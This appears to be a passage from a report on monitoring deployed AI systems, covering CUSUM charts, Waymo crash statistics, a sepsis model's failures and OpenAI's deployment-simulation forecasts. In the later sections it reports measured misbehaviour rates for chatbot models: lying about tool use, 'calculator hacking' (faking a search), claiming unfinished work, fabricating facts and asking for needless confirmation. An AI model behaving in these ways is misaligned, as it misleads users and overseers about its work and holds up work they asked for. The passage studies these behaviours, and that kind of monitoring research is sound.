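
An alarm sounds when Sₜ exceeds a threshold, h. The allowance, k, lies between the normal average, λ₀, and the average the operator wants to detect, λ₁. For counts like these, the best value is (λ₁ − λ₀)/ln(λ₁/λ₀), the monthly count that is equally probable under both averages. With averages of 5 and 7.5, this is 6.2, which the hospital can round to 6.

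With h set at 10, monthly counts of 7, 8, 7, 9, 8 and 8 give sums of 1, 3, 4, 7, 9 and 11. The alarm sounds in the sixth month, although no single count came near 12. On average, this chart takes about seven months to detect a rise to 7.5 and gives roughly one false alarm in 20 years, so it detects the rise faster than the control chart and gives fewer false alarms. A higher h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. If the number of missions varies, the operator should scale the expected count and the allowance to match.

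Change-point tests check whether two rates fit a finished record better than one. Suppose the robot made 30 emergency stops in the six months before an update and 48 in the six months after, over equal numbers of missions. If the rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time. That calculation is valid if the analyst took the split date from the version log. If the analyst instead tried all eleven possible dates in the year and kept the most striking result, chance would produce such a difference far more often, and the test would need a stricter threshold.

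All these calculations also assume that events are independent. If emergency stops cluster, counts vary more than the charts assume and false alarms become more common. Pan and colleagues warn that dependence in a stream of data can break the standard methods. An operator can reduce the problem by counting each cluster once, or by setting the limits from the spread of past monthly counts instead of a formula.

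### When inputs change and when performance changes

Failures can take a long time to accumulate, so operators also monitor the system's inputs. If the share of the robot's missions in crowded corridors rises from 14% to 30%, the number of such missions rises from about 35 to 75 a month. The hospital can detect this change within a month without judging mission outcomes. The change may not affect the failure rate, depending on how well the robot copes with crowds.

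Performance can also get worse while the inputs look the same. If the fire service declares a corridor an escape route, parking there becomes a hazardous failure, even though nothing the robot's sensors measure has changed. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring outputs too, including how often a system declines to act and how often people override it. They also list errors on sentinel cases, known examples that an operator can rerun at intervals. A drop in the score on an unchanged set of sentinel cases suggests that the system has changed, but a steady score doesn't rule out new situations that the set lacks.

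Large services have the opposite problem from the hospital, because almost every change is statistically detectable. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and the share about cooking rises from 10% to 10.1%, the difference is more than three standard deviations but almost certainly doesn't matter. A sensible operator decides beforehand how large a shift would justify an investigation, rather than investigating every statistically significant one.

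Late judgements make recent performance look better than it is. If reviewers need six weeks to watch the robot's video, the latest month always seems to have few failures. The hospital can wait until each month's review is complete, which adds six weeks to the delay in detecting any change. Or it can compare the number of failures found for each month after the same length of time. If half of a month's failures normally come to light within four weeks, finding four in that time suggests a final total of about eight, though an estimate from so few failures is rough.

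Frequent checking increases the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who tests each month's new data at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. With weekly tests the chance is 93%. Repeatedly testing the accumulated record increases it less, because successive tests share data, but ten equally spaced tests at the 5% level still give about a 19% chance of a false alarm. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests, which gives about 0.4% each for 12 tests. A CUSUM chart doesn't need this correction if the operator sets the threshold h from the average time between false alarms, since that figure already accounts for monthly checks.

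False alarms also become more frequent as the number of charts grows. A hospital that kept 20 separate control charts, each with one false alarm in 15 years, would have a false alarm about every nine months. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing will probably take the next one less seriously.

Hazardous failures are too rare for any chart to help much. A robot that runs 250 missions a month and meets its goal of one hazardous failure per 10,000 missions has one about every 40 months. If an update makes these failures ten times as frequent, the first still takes four months on average, and it may injure a patient.

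## What the records of deployed vehicles, clinical models and chatbots show

A large fleet of vehicles has enough crashes to count, whereas a hospital with a single robot may go years without a hazardous failure. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes that mileage, its crashes and a comparison with human drivers. Hospital prediction models and chatbots also have long records of use, but their failures are much harder to identify.

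### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's cars were in three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and the company estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
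| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The intervals come from a simple calculation that treats Waymo's crashes as independent and the human rate as exactly known. They cover chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not error in the human rate, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

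The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers only the first 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of this mileage. It sorted crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo applies the same methods to its newer data, but the newer results have not been peer reviewed.

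Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. At the human crash rate, that distance would produce about 1.9 such crashes on average, with a 15% chance of none.

### Where the human rate comes from

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of traffic mileage in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis used, which excludes freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

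The first adjustment is for place. Busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburban ones, so Waymo weights each part of a city in the human crash rate by its share of the taxis' mileage. The adjustment works by area, so Quartz (2026) overstated the match when it described the comparison as one with drivers on identical routes. The adjustment also cannot account for time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Waymo says crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if its taxis do more night driving than the public, the benchmark understates how often humans would crash under the same conditions.

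The second adjustment uses NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

A crash rate can almost double or halve depending on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate it is compared with has to count vehicles too. For the United States in 2022, police records show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

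*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles and compares this with roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The comparison is unreliable because the paper's incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software anomalies, while its autonomous mileage covers only California. The paper warns against relying on it.

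### An independent count

Waymo selects the data, designs the benchmark and runs the comparison, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The researchers read the written account of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known branding. This let them avoid estimating how many crashes humans fail to report.

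They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property or during manual driving, along with events that were not really crashes, which left 736 across all companies. They judged 159 of these reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities raises the ratio only slightly, to 0.33.

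The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers excluded. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the sample would give Waymo a rate 1.8 times that of human drivers. However, the researchers counted 64 as reportable crashes, and Waymo would need roughly 200 to match the human rate, so the finding would reverse only if they had misclassified a great many crashes.

The advantage also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in half a million miles, which is far too little driving to support a conclusion.

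The two human benchmarks also disagree most in San Francisco. The table gives injury crashes per million miles. The third column removes Waymo's correction for under-reporting, which makes its benchmark more like the institute's.

| City | Waymo's human benchmark | Same, uncorrected | IIHS human rate | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 0.86 |
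| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

Waymo's figure and the institute's agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which is reassuring because they come from separate analyses. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure is still 3.6 times the institute's. Part of the reason must be geography, since Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its taxis work, while the institute averages a whole urban area that includes Oakland. The institute also had to match many Californian crashes by place name because the coordinates were missing, and it may have missed some.

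Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer one for a downtown taxi, but the company's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends on it. Waymo's injury crash rate would be only 47% lower than the institute's human rate. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its count includes minor injuries that police might never hear about.

### What the reporting rule does to the record

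Both analyses depend on NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but not their mileage. Outsiders can therefore calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage, but not for most of its competitors.

NHTSA's crash-reporting rule originally covered any physical contact, however slight. Waymo says that 41% of its reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports, so a plot of minor crashes across that date will show a drop that doesn't reflect a change in driving.

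*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing types of crash instead of rates. One can calculate the share of crashes that involved turning across oncoming traffic, for example, without knowing how far the cars drove. In this preprint, that share for driverless cars was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. In rear-end collisions, robotaxis struck the other car about an eighth as often as they were struck, while for human drivers the two are equally common by definition.

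A crash type's share can fall because that type became rarer or because other types became more common, so the method cannot show that robotaxis crash less often. But the method covers every company that reports, and the pattern fits the reductions that Kusano and colleagues found at intersections.

Jang also found that the federal files can mislead analysts. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting "none" returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company. Towing is a poor measure of severity because companies tow any car that cannot resume driving itself. If an analyst counts every towed car as a serious crash, reversing crashes look ten times as common among robotaxis as among human drivers. The difference disappears when the analyst ignores tows of the robotaxi itself.

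Another problem for anyone who relies on the written accounts, as the institute did, is that the companies write them. Jang had a language model read the accounts and identify which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the robotaxi did, but the model agreed in only seven. Three human readers might do better than the model, but they would still be relying on the companies' accounts.

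### Empty cars and better drivers

Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured when they crash. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes the institute counted. Jang found that someone was injured in 44% of the crashes with passengers aboard and 14% of those without, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars explained about 42% of the gap in severity between Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes.

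Waymo replies that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is aboard. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. A rough check also supports Waymo's reply. If all of its crashes injured people as often as those with passengers did in Jang's data, its injury rate would rise by about 56% but still be some 72% below the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues also point out that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it out.

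Another objection is that average human drivers are a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. The institute accepts the comparison as legitimate but warns that doing better than the average driver does not make a car "safe".

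*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used professional drivers as the standard, comparing driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers and other human ride-hail drivers. Its crash rates range from about 14 to 64 per million miles, far above the police-reported rates, presumably because they include minor contacts. Waymo had about a million driverless miles in that comparison, so the study is weak evidence about the present fleet. It did find a higher rate for Cruise than for Waymo, which shows that one company's record can't stand in for another's. Waymo now says that no public data would support a comparison with taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

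### Too early for a claim about deaths

Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure assumed no deaths. The company says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

In the institute's data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six would be expected over Waymo's present distance, and chance alone would produce one or none about 2% of the time and two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo's category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes. If at most one of them was fatal, the record would already be fairly good evidence of a lower death rate, but if two were, it would not be. Waymo is right to wait, because a single crash shouldn't decide the question.

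Waymo also tested its software in simulated versions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers had caused, and a robotaxi may cause other kinds.

Many releases of the software also contributed to the mileage. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so nearly a fifth of the total came in the following three months. Waymo argues that pooling releases is normal in vehicle safety research and that splitting the miles would make the results less precise. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far. For the release running today, the company relies on separate tests and a safety case, and it describes the crash record as a check on that process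 after the fact.

### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, provided a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This measure is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't.

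Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The area under the curve was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). At the alert level the hospital would use, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

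These results come from one hospital, and another might have got better ones. But a later study there suggests why a developer's figure can be so much higher. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when scores from the whole hospital stay were included. The figure fell to 62% with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis seems to have come from data that doctors created when they already suspected it.

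Medical records can also make a correct alert look wrong because staff acted on it, a problem that crash records mostly avoid. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the log may show a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate when staff respond well.

A clinical model's risk estimates can also become less accurate over time. In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that used the models only to decide whom to check first might not notice, but one that treated everybody above a 20% predicted risk would treat more and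 more people who didn't need it. Doctors were not acting on these research models' predictions, so the study shows the effect of changes in patients and care, separate from any changes in treatment prompted by alerts.

National monitoring of medical AI would not reliably catch either problem. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) found roughly 950 reports in the US regulator's adverse event database for about 820 AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. The database does not record how often each device was used, so nobody can calculate a rate of adverse events from it. It also depends on someone recognising a fault, and a doctor who sees a missed diagnosis may well blame the disease or a colleague rather than the AI.

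### How ChatGPT changed between March and June 2023

Chatbot users often complain that a model has got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by putting the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

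Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that Chen and colleagues' paper confused behaviour with capability. Capability is what a model can do when prompted in the right way, while behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Every number in the original test was prime. The March version nearly always defaulted to "prime" and the June version to "not prime", so a change in the default answer looked like a loss of ability. The June version's code had mostly failed because the model put formatting marks around it that the test didn't remove. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that are not prime, the fall in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%.

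The criticism is sound, but changes in behaviour still matter to anyone who relies on a model. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen that software break in June, even if the model was as capable as before. Behaviour is therefore the right thing for an operational record to measure, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence of underlying capability. The 2023 models are no longer in use, and the paper is now mainly useful as a lesson in test design.

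### Usage data from assistants and agents

Recent studies use real conversations, which only the providers hold. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues had language models classify about a million messages so that no person needed to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to over 70% a year later. This shows how quickly a chatbot's operational profile can change, though the paper does not measure failures. A failure rate measured in June 2024 would reflect a different mix of conversations from the one a year later.

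*Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) came closer to reporting a failure rate. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also claimed that an update had cut the share of unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations by about 65%. But clinicians who judged the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so any measured rate depends considerably on who judges the answers. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good answer, trained the model to meet that definition and measured the results itself.

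For agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied how people oversee Anthropic's coding tool. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. These interruptions have the same weakness as the disengagements in California's road tests, because their number depends on how the person supervises as well as on the agent's mistakes.

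### Comparing the three records

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that records collected for monitoring often cannot support comparisons between systems. A comparison can fail because the recorded event is not what people care about, or because exposure, conditions or the parties' methods of capturing events differ. The records of vehicles, clinical models and chatbots have different weaknesses.

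| Record | Exposure | Ground truth | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Miles, if the company publishes them | Strong for airbags and serious injuries, weak for minor contacts | Many releases in one average, and new cities |
| Hospital models | Patients, known to each hospital but seldom pooled | A diagnosis that doctors' own actions affect | The model often stays fixed while patients and care change |
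| Chatbots and agents | Messages, sessions or users, known to the provider | A judgement by experts or another model | Models, users and tasks all change within months |

Vehicles have by far the best operational records, mainly because it is easy to verify outcomes such as whether an airbag deployed. A chatbot provider has vastly more data than Waymo, but more conversations don't help determine whether an answer was harmful. In the sepsis case, an outside hospital could disprove the developer's figure because it had its own patients' outcomes, but no outsider has equivalent data for a chatbot.

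Lin and colleagues also note that the organisation with the fullest data usually has an interest in the result. Waymo's approach is a workable compromise. It releases the mileage, crash identifiers and benchmark data, so others can redo the calculations and disagree in detail about the results for San Francisco.

### A good average can hide a bad situation

An overall failure rate weights each situation by how often it comes up, so rare situations barely affect it. Suppose that one mile in a thousand involves an unusual situation such as a school bus unloading children, and that a robotaxi is 20 times as likely as a human driver to have an injury crash there. If human drivers crash in that situation at their benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, it would add about 0.075 to Waymo's rate of 0.67. Waymo's advantage over human drivers would shrink only from 82% to 80%.

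Over 271 million miles, the same flaw would cause about 20 injury crashes, which an investigator could find by reading the reports. Serious injuries would be much harder to spot. Even at 20 times the human rate, the situation would produce only about one serious injury on average, with a 32% chance of none so far.

Splitting the record by situation soon leaves too little data for each one. The institute found three reportable crashes between driverless Waymo cars and cyclists in 50 million miles, a rate ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo might have been much safer around cyclists than human drivers or several times as dangerous. With over five times the mileage, Waymo now counts nine crashes that injured cyclists where it would expect 65 from human drivers, which is much more convincing. Stopped school buses are less common than cyclists, and no crash file records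 how often a taxi meets one, so the files can't give a rate per encounter.

The same problem is more extreme for clinical models and chatbots. About 7% of the stays in the Michigan study involved sepsis, so a model that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93% of stays. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. A chatbot that answered all of those messages badly and all others well would have a success rate of about 99.95%.

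## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

A chatbot developer about to release a new model has millions of conversations with the old model but none with the new one. The hospital robot's supplier faced the same problem after retraining, and could partly solve it by running the new release on old sensor recordings. OpenAI does something similar with text, using an unreleased model to regenerate replies in past real conversations and estimate how it will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

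### From an old conversation to a predicted rate

Analysts draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut off each conversation after the selected message. The new model then writes the next reply in an environment built to resemble the real product. Because the draw is random, the sample has roughly the same mix of requests as real use, unlike most benchmarks.

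An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. One example is calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser but behaves as though it had run a search. The analysts add any important new kind to their list and freeze the instructions for the graders, which are language models that label each reply. The predicted rate is the share of simulated replies that a grader flags, such as 20 in 100,000.

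After release, the analysts run the same frozen graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether their list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were. A grader that makes the same mistakes before and after release can make a forecast look accurate when both the predicted and measured rates are wrong.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, and the user cannot react to what the new model does. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

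### Four releases and twenty behaviours

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The study included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anything sent through OpenAI's API, so the rates cover only part of what the models do.

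They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as making up a tool's output or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The no-change baseline assumes that a new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. The adversarial-prompt baseline uses OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real prompts that have made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour to convert test scores into predicted rates. They fitted each line to only three points, one for each earlier model, which is very few.

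Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Predicting the direction of change

When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. For disallowed content that the adversarial prompts also cover, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while forecasts based on the prompts were right in seven (54%). The table also includes smaller changes and the blind forecasts, counted from the paper's full list.

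| Disallowed content | Cases | Simulation right | Adversarial prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5 times, three releases | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller changes, three releases | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All changes, GPT-5.4 only | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the large changes. These matter most when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows beforehand which changes will be large. Three of the prompts' six errors on large changes were ties, because every model scored zero on the extremism prompts and so they gave no direction. Four of the 13 large changes belong to the blind forecast. The simulation got all four right and the prompts got two, which is encouraging but rests on very few cases.

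A developer might use these forecasts to justify a value for φ, the probability in the robot calculations that a new version is no worse than the old one. In 16 cases the simulation predicted that a kind of disallowed content would become rarer, and in 11 of them (69%) it did. The worst miss was disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.2, which was predicted to fall but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. The robot's operator assumed a φ of 95% and still needed about 560 new missions, so a φ of 69% would not save much testing.

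### Predicting the rate itself

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies. The no-change forecast is GPT-5.2's rate in real use.

| Behaviour | No-change forecast | Simulation | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
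| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were accurate. Lying about tools became about three times as common, and the simulation had predicted the new rate to within 5%. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly vanish, but that behaviour became three times as common. The forecast was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large currently limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

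OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between predicted and actual rates, across 60 forecasts for three releases. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because some behaviours are always much more common than others and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes rates won't change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both, but the simulation's worst error was a factor of 21, against about 5 for the no-change forecast.

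The preregistered test compared the forecasts by how probable they made the observed counts. If a grader flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than no change on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). To calculate that p-value, the researchers took the 20 differences in score and recomputed their average with every possible combination of plus and minus signs, since each difference could equally have gone either way if neither method were better. About two thirds of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real results did. The first forecasts, from March, had also failed to beat no change (p = 0.64), and so had the blind forecasts from April (p = 0.20).

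The simulation's April result looked better partly because of a copying error. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and reported the correction even though it made their own method compare less well. A few behaviours largely determine the average score, because the scoring gives most weight to common behaviours and very large errors. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have had the better average, so results from one release are not enough to establish which method is more accurate.

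Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. This pattern is partly a result of how the behaviours were grouped, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those that changed most.

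The simulation predicted rates better than the adversarial prompts did for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). The researchers say this result should not count as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Beating the prompts is also a weak test, since the no-change forecast beat them by almost as much on the same score. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the prompt-based forecast was 0.7 cases per 100,000, the no-change forecast was 13.3, and the real rate was 11.4. Prompts chosen because they once caused trouble are useful for stress-testing a model but not for estimating how often the trouble will arise.

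### Finding behaviour nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. The audit therefore caught every significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations, but there was only one, and it was fairly common.

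For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. An audit of 700,000 real replies found none. A behaviour occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in such a sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The result supports the prediction only if the audit would catch any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and a single past success is weak evidence that it would. This approach does not cover rarer failures, which need other methods.

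### Unrealistic environments and changed conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change between releases. Once a model is in use, the researchers can separate the two by having it reply again to conversations from its own period. For GPT-5.4,

predicted rate / actual rate = (simulated on old conversations / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / actual rate)

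The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures how unrealistic the environment was. The two can cancel, so a forecast will be exactly right by luck if changed conversations halve the prediction and an unrealistic environment doubles it.

The largest GPT-5.4 errors came mostly from the environment. If the environment had been reproduced perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software produced simulated replies differently from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce because calculator hacking, for example, involves a web browser, and the web changes all the time.

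Encouragingly, most of the error may have been an engineering problem. But conversations effectively changed little between these releases, partly because the models were so similar. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly. If a new model could book flights, for example, people would start asking it to, and the old conversations would contain few such requests.

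### Rates that change within one release

Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week under the same model. This variation was larger than the change from one release to the next, except for the behaviours that changed most between releases. The researchers cannot tell how much of the weekly variation came from users and how much came from OpenAI's adjustments to its systems during each release, including to the model's standing instructions.

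An assessor who splits a chatbot's record at each new model number may still be averaging over several different systems, so the log also needs the date and version of the chatbot's standing instructions. Weekly variation makes it harder to attribute a change to a new model, since a rate that rises by half after a release may have risen as much in some earlier week.

Timing also complicates checking the forecasts. The researchers based the GPT-5.4 forecasts on GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January, then compared them with real use from 12 to 26 March. The newest of those conversations were nearly six weeks old when the comparison period began, and a different fortnight might have given a different result. Williams and colleagues now think it would probably have been better to sample only the latest conversations.

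### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying sessions is much harder with agents because a single session can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which may change a file or contact another computer. Recreating everything exactly is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses.

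The test covered about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The model simulating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce.

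That is a good result, but GPT-5.4 was also simulating the tools, and a judge may miss flaws in text from a model like itself. For its July 2026 system card on GPT-5.6, a document published alongside the model, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and the simulated endings won only 42% of the time. The model under test had also changed, so the stronger judge may not fully explain the lower figure. Realistic endings matter only as a way to get the failure rates right, and when GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones.

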